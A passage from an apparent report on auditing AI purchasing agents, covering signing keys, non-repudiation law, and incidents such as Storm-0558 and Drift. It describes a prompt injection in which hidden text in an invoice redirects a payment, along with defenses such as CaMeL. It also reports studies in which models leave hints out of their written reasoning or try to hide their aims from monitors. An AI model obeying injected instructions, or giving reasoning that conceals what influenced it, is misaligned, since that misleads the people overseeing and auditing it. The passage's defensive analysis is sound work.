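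The paper proposes research directions and doesn't test a working system. The researchers acknowledge that many online accounts identify only a pseudonym, and that no comparable login system exists for agents dealing directly with one another. Collecting identity information also creates a target for thieves and can discourage whistleblowers, so they don't think every use of an agent should require it. They also leave open which actions to link to a person, since linking every mouse click is probably infeasible.

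### An instruction hidden in an invoice

Even a complete chain from a legal person to an instance can leave out what caused the action. Suppose the right supplier's invoice contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send payment to another supplier's account. The runtime extracted the text from the PDF and put it in the model's context window, and the model requested a payment to that account. This is a prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in material that a model will read.

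The employee authorised the session to pay the invoice, and the session requested the payment. The server's signature on the token and the session's signature on the request are both valid. An auditor who checked only these records would correctly identify the instance and the employee, but might wrongly blame the employee for the choice of payee.

Computer scientists call this kind of failure the confused-deputy problem. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also contained the system's billing file. A user without access to that directory asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the billing records because the system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's.

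The purchasing agent is in the compiler's position because it had access to the company's bank account and whoever wrote the hidden text did not. Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model receives the employee's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. It therefore has no reliable way to tell an instruction from material it should only read.

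Delegated tokens don't solve this, because the agent used the authority that the employee had given it. A narrower permission would help. If the runtime obtained a token that allowed payments only to the account in the company's supplier register, the bank would reject a payment to the hidden account number.

### Records that help to find the cause

A wrong payment doesn't by itself point to an attack. *OpenPort Protocol*, a 2026 proposal for controlling agents' access to tools, lists several ways an agent can go wrong, including calling the wrong tool, using the wrong arguments, retrying unexpectedly and following untrusted input. To tell these apart, an auditor needs more than the payment request:

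| Extra record | What it would show in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The source of each input | The account number came from an outside document, not from the employee |
| The extracted text and the original PDF | The model received a sentence that a person opening the PDF wouldn't see |
| The source of each value in the payment request | The amount and the account number came from the invoice, although the supplier register listed another account |
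| The approval screen exactly as it appeared | The employee saw the right supplier's name but no account number |

The last record can change who seems to be at fault. Suppose the employee clicked "approve" on a screen that showed the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number, but not the account number. The approval record would contain a valid signature for a payment of £18,400, but the employee could not have spotted the wrong account.

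Tracking sources can also prevent a bad payment. Booth and colleagues want what an agent may do to depend partly on where its prompts and data came from. A runtime could then block payments to any payee whose account number came only from an outside document.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system along these lines called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside documents. A second model extracts information from the documents but can't call tools. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and checks those labels before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

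CaMeL's labels would let an auditor trace the account number to the invoice, but most agents don't work this way. If one model reads everything and writes the payment request directly, the runtime can record what the model read but not which parts influenced the request.

### Testing which input caused the payment

The auditor can instead rerun the session with a dummy payment tool, as for a changed system prompt, and vary one input. The effect of input *i* is

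Δᵢ = P(wrong payee, with *i*) − P(wrong payee, without *i*),

where P is the proportion of reruns in which the model names the wrong payee. Suppose this happens in 46 of 50 reruns with the original invoice and in none of 50 after the auditor deletes the hidden sentence. The effect is 92 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the sentence caused the payment. Removing the entire invoice would be a poor test, because the agent would then have nothing to pay.

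This method can miss a cause when two inputs have the same effect. Suppose a note in the agent's memory repeated the false account number. Deleting only the invoice's sentence or only the note might change nothing, because the one left would still mislead the model. The auditor would have to remove both. With 12 inputs, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and testing each 50 times would take 204,800 reruns.

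*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by starting with large blocks of text and narrowing them down to the passages that contribute most to a model's output. The same group later reported in *AttnTrace* that TracLLM could still take hundreds of seconds to analyse a single response. AttnTrace is faster because it uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. An auditor can't get those weights through an ordinary API.

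Asking another language model to read the log and name the cause takes fewer resources but has been unreliable. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators had marked the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but this accuracy is useful only for deciding what to investigate first.

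Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that some remedies, such as reversing an agent's action, could depend on an auditor certifying that the agent was prompt-injected. The auditor would need access to the session's text, and the company may resist giving it on privacy grounds.

### Does the model's stated reason show its intent?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company could save this text in its log. Experiments show that such reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the model. If the purchasing model wrote "the supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account", the sentence would seem to reveal both the cause and the model's intent, but it could omit another influence on the decision.

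In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A hidden instruction in an invoice could likewise change whom a model pays without appearing in the model's explanation.

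The rate of misleading explanations varies widely with the model and the test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) measured how often models gave contradictory answers to reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and justified both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. A low rate on this test doesn't mean that a model's explanations include every influence on its answers, since the same version of Claude often left the hints out of its explanations.

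Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't complete a task without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models struggled to hide their aims from a monitor on tasks that required several written steps. Copying an account number from an invoice needs no such steps, so the reasoning recorded for the payment could easily leave out the real cause.

It also matters when the model wrote the text. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time in its reasoning but 61.9% of the time in its final answers. Reasoning saved before the payment is therefore probably harder for a model to shape deliberately than an explanation it gives an employee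 afterwards. However, several providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the purchasing company may not have the original.

The saved reasoning can still help the auditor choose which inputs to test. If it mentions new bank details, the auditor should first look for them in the invoice and the agent's memory, then rerun the session with those details removed. Even if it doesn't mention them, the auditor has to test the invoice.

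## Who holds the key, and can its holder deny the record?

Suppose the bank produces the request for the £18,400 payment, validly signed with the session's key, and the company replies that it never ordered the payment. Whether that denial is believable depends on who could have signed with the key. If only one program could use it, the denial is hard to believe, but if 20 engineers could use it too, any of them might have signed the request.

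### The technical claim and the legal one

Security standards define non-repudiation as evidence, and none claims that it prevents denial. The international standard, ISO/IEC 13888, describes it as producing and keeping verifiable evidence about a claimed event, so that a third party can settle a dispute over whether the event happened. RFC 4949, the IETF's security glossary, defines it as protection against a false denial of having taken part in a communication, and notes that such a denial is still possible. NIST's key-management guidance treats non-repudiation as a legal decision in which cryptography is only one element.

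ISO guidance also distinguishes several kinds of such evidence. Evidence of approval shows who was responsible for a message's content, evidence of sending shows who sent it, and evidence of knowledge shows that the recipient recognised what it contained. The bank would like evidence that someone at the company approved the payment, but a signature that the runtime adds automatically is evidence of sending.

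A valid signature supports the technical claim that a particular key signed these bytes. The bank needs the legal claim that the company is bound by the payment. Either claim can be true without the other. The bank's contract might bind the company without a signature, by making it responsible for any request with the right access token. Conversely, *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) points out that people have always been able to repudiate a handwritten signature by saying that it is a forgery, or that it is genuine but was obtained by fraud or undue influence.

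*Electronic Commerce* (Bohm, Brown and Gladman, 2000), a paper on who bears the risk of online fraud, blames this double meaning for much of the confusion between lawyers and engineers. A person may be legally bound by a signature whether or not they made it, while a technical assessment may find only that they very probably did. Slaw's *the myth of non repudiation* (2012), a commentary on a Canadian legal site, criticises engineers and sellers of e-signature products for suggesting that technology can take away the ability to deny a record. Some designers put a "non-repudiation" bit in digital certificates. McCullagh and Caelli object that a single bit can't establish who signed. Later editions of the certificate standard renamed the bit "content commitment".

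### Six places to keep a signing key

| Where the key is | Who can cause a signature | Who can copy the key | Whom a valid signature implicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own environment | The model, anyone who can influence its input, and staff with access | The same people | Anyone who has had access, possibly including outsiders |
| The runtime | The runtime, engineers who can change it, and intruders | Administrators and anyone who can read its memory | The company, or someone who broke in |
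| A cloud key service | Anyone the company's access rules allow | Normally nobody at the company | The company, someone with its cloud credentials, or the cloud provider |
| A hardware module | Anyone who can log in to the module | Normally nobody, except through an authorised backup | The company, or someone with a login |
| Split among several parties | Enough of the parties acting together | Nobody alone | Enough of the parties to complete a signature |
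| An outside notary | The notary, usually at the company's request | The notary | The notary for the signature, and the company for what it submitted |

Keeping the key in the agent's own environment is the weakest of these arrangements, even though it might seem to give the agent its own signature. An agent that can run commands can print the file containing the key, and the key may then appear in every log of the conversation. Keeping the key in the runtime avoids this, but an engineer who can change the runtime's code can still make the runtime sign anything.

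With a cloud key service, the private key stays in the cloud provider's hardware. The runtime sends the hash of a payment request, and the service checks the caller's permissions, returns a signature and logs the call. An administrator at the purchasing company could give an engineer permission to sign and withdraw it two minutes later, but the provider's log would normally show both changes. The log usually records which account requested a signature, so it won't identify the session if all 64 sessions use one account.

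Splitting a key lets two parties sign together without either of them ever having the whole key. Suppose the company holds *x*₁ and a notary holds *x*₂, with *sk* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes

*s* = *k* + *c* · *sk*,

where *k* is a fresh secret number and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. The company can compute *k*₁ + *c* · *x*₁ and the notary *k*₂ + *c* · *x*₂, and the sum of the two results is a valid signature. (All the sums use remainders after division by a large prime number. Real protocols, such as the one in RFC 9591, add steps to stop one party from cheating.)

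A valid signature implicates both parties because both have to take part. But if any two of three parties can sign, the signature looks the same whichever pair made it, so each party can blame the other two. An auditor would learn more from two ordinary signatures made with separate keys, which show who took part.

Figuera compares projects that issue receipts for agents' actions by where they keep their signing keys. In the Agent Passport System, the acting agent signs the receipt. In Agent Receipts, the agent's platform signs it, and in AgentROA, a gateway under the operator's control does. Signet lets the tool's server sign its responses with its own key. In most of these designs, the key is on the operator's side, so the signature can't protect an outsider from a dishonest operator.

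### Why uncopyable keys can still sign the wrong thing

In 2000, Bohm and colleagues used smart cards to describe a weakness of secure hardware. A card's key may be secret even from its owner, but the card cannot check what the terminal's screen shows. A fraudulent shop terminal could show the customer one purchase while sending the card a different transaction to authorise, such as a larger payment or a new mortgage on the customer's home. The card would produce a valid signature for that transaction, even though the key never left the card.

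A hardware module at the purchasing company would have the same weakness. It typically receives a 32-byte hash, which doesn't reveal the payee or the amount. An intruder who controls the runtime can submit the hash of any payment and receive a genuine signature without obtaining the key. The thieves who took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 exploited a similar weakness by changing what its signers saw on screen.

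The company can reduce this risk by having the signing service read the whole payment request. The service could then compare the payee with the supplier register, refuse large amounts without a separate approval, and compute the hash itself. It could also count its signatures. If the count rises faster than the number of signed requests in the company's log, someone is obtaining signatures that the log doesn't show. These checks limit what an intruder can do, but the service will still sign any payment that passes them all, whoever requests it.

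### Can a signature show that the model acted?

Even perfect protection of the key would leave a problem that is specific to AI systems. An outsider may want to know whether the model requested the payment or an employee did, and a signature can't settle this by itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model isn't a legal person. It can't owe money or be a party to a lawsuit, so a record can bind only a person or an organisation behind it.
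2. A model can't keep a key secret from whoever runs it, since that party can read everything in its context window. In an ordinary deployment, the deployer therefore controls either the key or the service that uses it.
3. The check on a signature uses only the public key, the message and the signature. Its result doesn't depend on why the key signed.
4. The deployer's staff could therefore write a payment request themselves and obtain a signature that passes exactly the same check.

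It follows that the signature can commit the deployer to the payment, but can't prove to an outsider that the model produced it. The same point can be put in terms of probability:

odds after seeing the signature = odds before × P(valid signature | model wrote the request) / P(valid signature | employee wrote the request).

If the runtime signs every request it receives, both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is therefore also about 1, and the signature does not change the odds.

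This may not matter in the dispute between the bank and the company, because the company could be responsible either way. It matters more if someone has promised to cover an agent's mistakes, as American Express plans to do for eligible customers. A company whose employee typed the wrong account number would then gain by blaming the agent. An employee accused of fraud may need to prove that the model chose the payee.

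Attested keys are the best reply to the argument, because they undermine its second premise. A protected program can create a key and use it only for requests it extracts from the model's output, so staff cannot call the key directly. But an employee could open a session and tell the model to request exactly this payment. The model would have produced the request, but only by repeating what the employee dictated. To rule this out, the outsider needs trustworthy evidence of the session's inputs as well as its outputs.

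A receipt from the bank helps much less here, because the bank would issue the same receipt if an engineer had typed the request by hand.

With a split key, the value of the evidence depends on what the other party checks before it signs. A notary who signs any hash it receives adds no information about the model. An inference provider is better placed because it runs the model and could sign each reply. Staff at the purchasing company then couldn't invent a reply naming a particular payee and amount without the provider's help, although they could still instruct the model to produce one. This protection is lost if the company runs the model itself.

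### A definition of non-repudiation for agents

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose a definition that covers AI agents directly. Their main concern is research fraud, so they want an outside service to sign a record of each experiment so that researchers can't later alter or deny what their programs produced. They extend the idea to the actions of agents.

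In the definition, a rule *D* selects which actions the log must include, such as tool calls, file changes and the creation of sub-agents. For each selected action *x*ₖ, the log must contain an entry that binds together the identity *α*ₖ of the agent that performed it, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session. After the session, nobody can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the log and finding the altered entry. Keita and Homan call these guarantees existence, content and order.

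They also require completeness, which means that a selected action must be unable to take effect until its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry.

Their software, K-Veritas, implements this with a hash chain. An outside service signs an opening record that fixes *D*, the session and the start time. A hook, which is software that runs where the agent calls its tools, then adds an entry before each selected action takes effect. When the session closes, the service signs the last hash. The service never receives the underlying data, and the operator never holds the signing key. Each entry also identifies the top-level agent and any sub-agent involved, so nobody can later reassign an action to another agent unnoticed.

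Suppose the purchasing company had used such a system on 3 March, with payments among the selected actions:

| Requirement | What the log would establish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The company recorded that this session requested the payment | The hook could have named the wrong session when it made the entry |
| Content | The payee, amount and reply haven't changed since the session closed | An employee could have supplied the payee |
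| Order | The session read the invoice before it paid | Order doesn't prove that the invoice caused the payment |
| Completeness | No payment through the hook lacks an entry | Anyone with the service account's token could have bypassed the hook |

As with any hash chain, the company could also rewrite entries until an outsider received the last hash. If the session closed at 14:20, the company would have almost 17 minutes after the payment to do this. The definition allows this because it only rules out changes made after the session. For payments, the company should send a hash to the service after every entry.

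The company could also abandon an awkward session before the closing signature. For experiments, K-Veritas records every run that its observer detects, including failed and interrupted ones, so researchers can't quietly publish only the best. An auditor would need a similar list of agent sessions that opened but never closed.

Keita and Homan acknowledge that software of this kind can't withstand an attacker who controls the operating system. Someone who stole the service's signing key could also produce valid records of anything. They report 43 public records of computing experiments, but no test results for agent sessions. The proposal usefully specifies what a log should preserve. It would stop the purchasing company from changing its account later, but not from recording a false one at the start.

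### When the law holds a company to its agent's actions

The EU regulates electronic signatures through eIDAS, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). The UK kept a version after leaving the EU. In the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a signatory is a natural person, and a legal person such as a company creates an electronic seal instead. An AI agent can't be either kind of person, so if the purchasing company's runtime seals a payment request, the seal is the company's.

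Under the regulation, a "qualified" seal has a stronger legal effect than an ordinary one because it creates a presumption that the sealed data is intact and its stated origin is correct. A qualified seal requires certified equipment and a certificate from an officially approved provider. The presumption would help the bank show that the request came from the company, but it wouldn't help anyone show which session or person inside the company caused it. The session keys in the purchasing case wouldn't meet the requirements for a qualified seal, but a court still couldn't reject their signatures as evidence merely because they were electronic or unqualified.

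For an "advanced" signature by a person, Article 26 requires a high level of confidence that the signatory can use the signing key under their sole control. If the runtime held an employee's personal key and signed on every request from the model, it would be difficult to argue that the employee had sole control. The signatory doesn't have to possess the key, because the regulation allows an approved provider to manage a signing device on their behalf. The employee could therefore use a remote service that waits for their approval before each signature. For a company's seal, Article 36 requires control but not sole control, so several employees can have access.

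These rules don't change contract law. They also don't apply to trust services that a defined group uses only among its own members under an agreement. The purchasing company's arrangement with its bank may fit this description, in which case the agreement will probably determine whether the payment binds the company.

US law deals more directly with automated contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Under Massachusetts's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Maine's version also provides that other law determines the contract's terms. If the purchasing agent had ordered goods from a supplier's sales agent, the company couldn't escape the contract merely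 because no employee had read it.

Section 9 of UETA, not section 14, covers whose agent acted. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. A party can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A signature from a carefully protected key would be strong evidence, and a shared access token would be weaker.

In 2024, the UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Between the parties to a contract, it attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure they have agreed. If they have agreed nothing, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other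 party knew or should have known that the person didn't expect it. For example, a supplier whose hidden text redirected a payment would have difficulty relying on any resulting contract.

### Who has to prove that a thief used the key?

Suppose the company says an intruder used its key. The bank can't see inside the company's systems, and the company may have no trace of the intruder. The outcome may then depend on which of them has to prove its case.

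English law has long put the burden on the party relying on a signature. Bohm and colleagues note that under an Act of 1882, a bank that pays a forged cheque must generally refund its customer, however skilful the forgery. They found that some banks were using contracts to reverse this rule for online banking, by making customers responsible for any instruction with the right password. They thought this unfair, because ordinary customers couldn't secure their computers and the banks knew the passwords too. They also argued that nobody could meet the "sole control" condition in the EU's signature law of the time, since no available device could reliably keep a key safe.

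Bohm and colleagues illustrate the danger with the case of a police constable who complained about cash withdrawals he hadn't made. The bank insisted that nobody else could have made them, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal after the bank refused to give his lawyers evidence about its computer systems.

In the same year, McCullagh and Caelli criticised an article in UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The article let a recipient who had properly applied an agreed checking procedure treat a message as the apparent sender's until the sender gave notice that it wasn't. McCullagh and Caelli read this as making the supposed signer prove a forgery. Australia rejected the approach in 1999, and its law binds apparent senders only to messages they sent or authorised. In the US, Froomkin's *Article 2B as Legal Software for Electronic Contracting* questioned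 draft rules that would ordinarily have made consumers liable when someone else misused their digital signatures.

McCullagh and Caelli thought neither rule worked on an ordinary computer. Malicious software could steal a key without leaving a trace, so a victim couldn't prove the theft and a recipient couldn't disprove a false claim of theft. When someone signs on paper, an independent witness can watch. McCullagh and Caelli argued that electronic signing needs trusted equipment to do a similar job, and that the burden of proof could then fairly stay with the recipient.

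The traditional rule protects a customer who can't inspect the bank's systems. In the purchasing case the roles are partly reversed, because the company is the customer and runs the system that signs. Bohm and colleagues argue that whoever provides the technical infrastructure should carry the risk of its faults. On that principle, the company should be responsible for weaknesses in its runtime and the bank for weaknesses in its API.

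Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Its record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. But a bank and a business customer can agree to drop this rule, unless the business is among the smallest, so the purchasing company may have given up the protection when it opened the account.

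### The case for letting people deny some records

Email shows what can go wrong when signatures last longer than anyone needs them. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) so that the receiving server can detect a forged sender address. The receiving server needs the signature only around the time of delivery, but the signature usually stays with the stored message. If someone steals the message years later, the signature can prove to strangers that the message is genuine. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and readers could verify many of them this way.

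The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in 2020 that Google should regularly replace its DKIM keys and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a signature on a stolen one would no longer prove that it was authentic. The receiving server would lose no protection, because it checks each message before the key becomes public. In 2019, he and two colleagues had proposed KeyForge, an email system based on the same idea.

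Bohm and colleagues treated publishing a key as a trick, because a dishonest signer could publish a key and then claim that a thief had made an earlier signature. With DKIM, publication follows a schedule known in advance, so nobody can use it to disown one inconvenient message.

The same concern applies to AI systems, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in an email. If a provider signed every reply with a lasting key, someone who stole a user's conversation about an illness could prove it was real. The provider could authenticate ordinary conversation with a MAC instead, which would let the user check a reply but not prove to anyone else that it was genuine. The purchasing company could sign payment requests with keys it never publishes, and use a MAC for its employees' conversations with the agent.

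Deniability also has drawbacks. Journalists use DKIM signatures to check leaked documents, and a provider could use deniable records to disown harmful advice from its chatbot. It would be fairer to let the user request a signed copy of a conversation than to leave that choice to the provider. Even after an old key is published, anyone with a signed message timestamped before publication could still show that the signature was made when only the key's holder should have been able to make it.

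## What can still be attributed when keys are shared or stolen?

A shared or stolen key still makes valid signatures, so the auditor needs other evidence of who signed. Some of that evidence comes from the details of the request, and the rest depends on when an outsider first received each record and how long a thief could have had the key.

### One key for 64 sessions

If all 64 purchasing sessions sign with one key, a valid signature on the £18,400 request fits each of them equally well. The auditor's uncertainty about which session acted is

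*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that session *i* sent the request. If every session has a probability of 1/64, *H* is 6 bits. A clue that halves the number of equally likely candidates removes one bit.

Suppose the company's log records when each session called a tool but not what it asked for, and each session calls a tool every 20 seconds on average. Together, the sessions make 3.2 calls a second. If the company's clock and the bank's could differ by up to a second, the auditor has to consider every call logged between 14:03:06 and 14:03:08, or about six calls.

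The network address doesn't narrow this down, because all the sessions run in one program and the bank sees the same address for each. If the company instead ran 16 sessions on each of four machines, the address would remove two bits of uncertainty.

The amount and the payee are more useful. Perhaps the agent had read an invoice for £18,400 in only two of the six sessions. These could be two branches of one conversation, if the employee regenerated a reply while the agent was still working on the first reply. Both branches would then contain the invoice, so the auditor would need evidence from after they split.

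| Evidence | Sessions left | Bits left | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature with the shared key | 64 | 6 | Someone outside the service has a copy of the key |
| Time, to within a second | About 6 | 2.6 | The clocks differ by more than a second |
| Network address | About 6 | 2.6 | An intruder sent the request through the company's server |
| Amount and payee | 2 | 1 | Someone edited the log, or the runtime mixed up two sessions |

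If a further clue made one branch nine times as likely as the other, about 0.5 bits of uncertainty would remain. An auditor who named the likelier branch would still have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

These clues are weaker than a signature made with a session's own key, because anyone who can send a request can choose its time, amount and payee. The auditor also can't treat the timing and the invoice as independent confirmations, because a bug that filed one session's entries under another's ID would make both point to the wrong session.

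Elimination also works only if one of the 64 sessions sent the request. If an engineer sent it with a copy of the key, the auditor could rule out 63 sessions and wrongly blame the last one.

It is hard to say how often AI agents share credentials. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, and by as much as 144 to 1. These figures cover service accounts, access tokens and automated workflows as well as AI agents, and they don't show how many agents use each credential. The purchasing company's service account would count as one identity whether it served one session or 64. Within a company, an auditor can measure sharing directly by counting the session IDs logged with each key ID.

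### What a signature shows after a theft

Suppose a thief has copied the key, and the auditor wants to know whether a session or the thief signed the payment request. The likelihood ratio depends on when the request was signed. Once the thief had the key, a valid signature was equally probable either way, so it doesn't change the odds, just as it doesn't when deciding between the model and an employee. Before then, he had practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so a signature from that period rules him out.

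For a later request, the auditor has to rely on its contents and on how often each party used the key. Suppose the sessions sent 100 requests for every one the thief sent. For a request picked at random, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a session. But this request paid the wrong party. If the sessions make that mistake in one payment out of 1,000 and the thief does it on purpose nine times out of ten, the odds become

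100 × 0.001 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11,

which gives about a 10% chance that a session sent the request. If the agent is less reliable and pays the wrong party once in 50 payments, the chance rises to 69%. The auditor's answer therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the agent's error rate, and a company that wants to blame a thief has a reason to claim that its agent rarely makes mistakes.

### The Microsoft key that was out of use

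A signature made with a stolen key can point to the thief if the rightful holder has stopped using the key. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own access tokens and read email at 22 organisations. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft's own identity system wasn't signing tokens with the key, so investigators could treat each signature as the intruder's.

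Before anyone suspected the key, the forged tokens misled investigators by identifying the intruder as the owner of each mailbox. Microsoft first assumed the group had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on the same theory, which proved wrong.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion through a log of access to its mailboxes. It had written a rule that raised an alarm when an unusual application opened a mailbox. Only customers who paid for a premium licence had this log, and Microsoft couldn't supply past entries to the others. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department, which didn't have the log, that the intruder had taken its data on 21 June. Microsoft later provided audit logs that showed access from 6 June.

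Nobody has established when the theft took place. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, and its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described the most probable one. In that explanation, a system crash in April 2021 left the key in a snapshot of the computer's memory, and the group reached the snapshot through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough. In March 2024 it added a correction saying it had never found a snapshot containing the key.

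The thief could therefore have taken the key at any time between 2016 and May 2023. If someone had kept a login token from 2019 as evidence that a certain person had used an account, a trusted timestamp could prove that the token existed in 2019, but not that the key was still secret then.

### A timeline for the purchasing agent

The purchasing company is in a better position if it can show when the theft became possible. Suppose it uses one signing key for the whole service, valid from 1 January to 31 December:

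1. On 24 February at 09:00, an engineer copies a backup containing the key to a server that anyone on the internet can reach.
2. On 3 March at 14:03:07, the bank receives the £18,400 request.
3. On 12 March at 10:15, the company discovers the exposed backup. The server kept no record of downloads, so the company can't tell who copied the key or when.
4. At 11:00, the company revokes the key and informs the bank.
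5. At 11:20, the bank stops accepting the key.

The auditor should sort the signed records by when an outsider first held each record or its hash, not by the dates written inside them.

| When an outsider first held the record | What the signature is worth |
|---|---|
| Before 09:00 on 24 February | It still rules out anyone who took the key from the backup |
| From 09:00 on 24 February to 11:20 on 12 March | It fits a session and a thief equally well |
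| After 11:20 on 12 March | Nothing by itself, even if the record has a January date |

The disputed payment is in the doubtful period. At 212 payments a day, the company's rate on 3 March, that period contains about 3,400 payments, and the bank's own records confirm that about 11,400 requests arrived before it. For actions that only the company recorded, without outside timestamps, every signature since 1 January would be in doubt. Some records in the last group may be genuine. For example, the company might find an old signed file in April and timestamp it then, but the auditor would need other evidence to accept it.

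If nobody had noticed the exposed backup, the doubtful period would have lasted until the key expired, and would have covered about 66,000 payments.

Now suppose each key lasts ten minutes. The key in the backup would probably have expired before a stranger found it. Even if a thief had copied it immediately, he could have sent new requests for at most ten minutes, in which time the company typically makes four or five payments. The £18,400 request would have used a key issued at 14:00 on 3 March, so to send it, a thief would have had to steal that key within three minutes of its issue.

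A thief could still use an expired key to backdate a record, so the auditor would need outside timestamps here too. Short lifetimes also don't help if the intruder stays inside the runtime and copies each new key, or steals the issuing service's own key. They would also make the system less reliable, since a failure of the issuing service would stop all the company's payments within ten minutes.

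### Drift: an intruder with a chatbot's access

Drift is an AI chatbot from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. Many businesses had used OAuth tokens to connect it to their customer databases at Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported for Google that intruders used stolen tokens to copy data from these databases between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The intruders then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens on 20 August.

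The tokens worked without the chatbot, so an entry under Drift's account didn't prove that the chatbot had done anything. Businesses had to separate the intruders' queries from Drift's normal ones using the same kinds of clues an auditor would use for a shared key. Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses and four user-agent strings, which are the names programs send to identify themselves when making a request. They also advised businesses to review the queries for unusual activity. The intruders had deleted their query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs.

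Some of these clues were stronger than others. One user-agent string, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", was specific enough for Google to label it malicious. Another belonged to a Python library that many legitimate programs use. Eighteen of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A query from Tor probably didn't come from the chatbot, but its address didn't reveal who had sent it. More careful intruders could have copied Drift's user-agent string and rented a server from the same cloud company, which would have left only the queries as evidence.

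The doubtful period was also much longer than the ten or so days of known misuse. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. A customer relying on Drift's account as evidence of what the chatbot did should therefore treat entries from March onwards as doubtful, even though Google found no misuse before August.

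Customers learned the extent of the theft in stages. On 20 August, Salesloft told them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google published a warning on 26 August, and one of its analysts told CyberScoop that the theft might have affected over 700 organisations. Two days later, Google found that the intruders had also used tokens for Drift's email feature, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer that had checked only its Salesforce records on 21 August would have had to investigate again.

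### Nikon: a valid signature on a false picture

A key can lose its value as evidence even if nobody steals it. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that the camera would also sign pictures it hadn't taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack demonstrated this. He took an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw image format and inserted it into a file from a second camera that had no signing certificate. He then used the signing camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several images into one, and the camera signed the result. The signature correctly identified Horshack's camera but supported a false account of where the picture came from.

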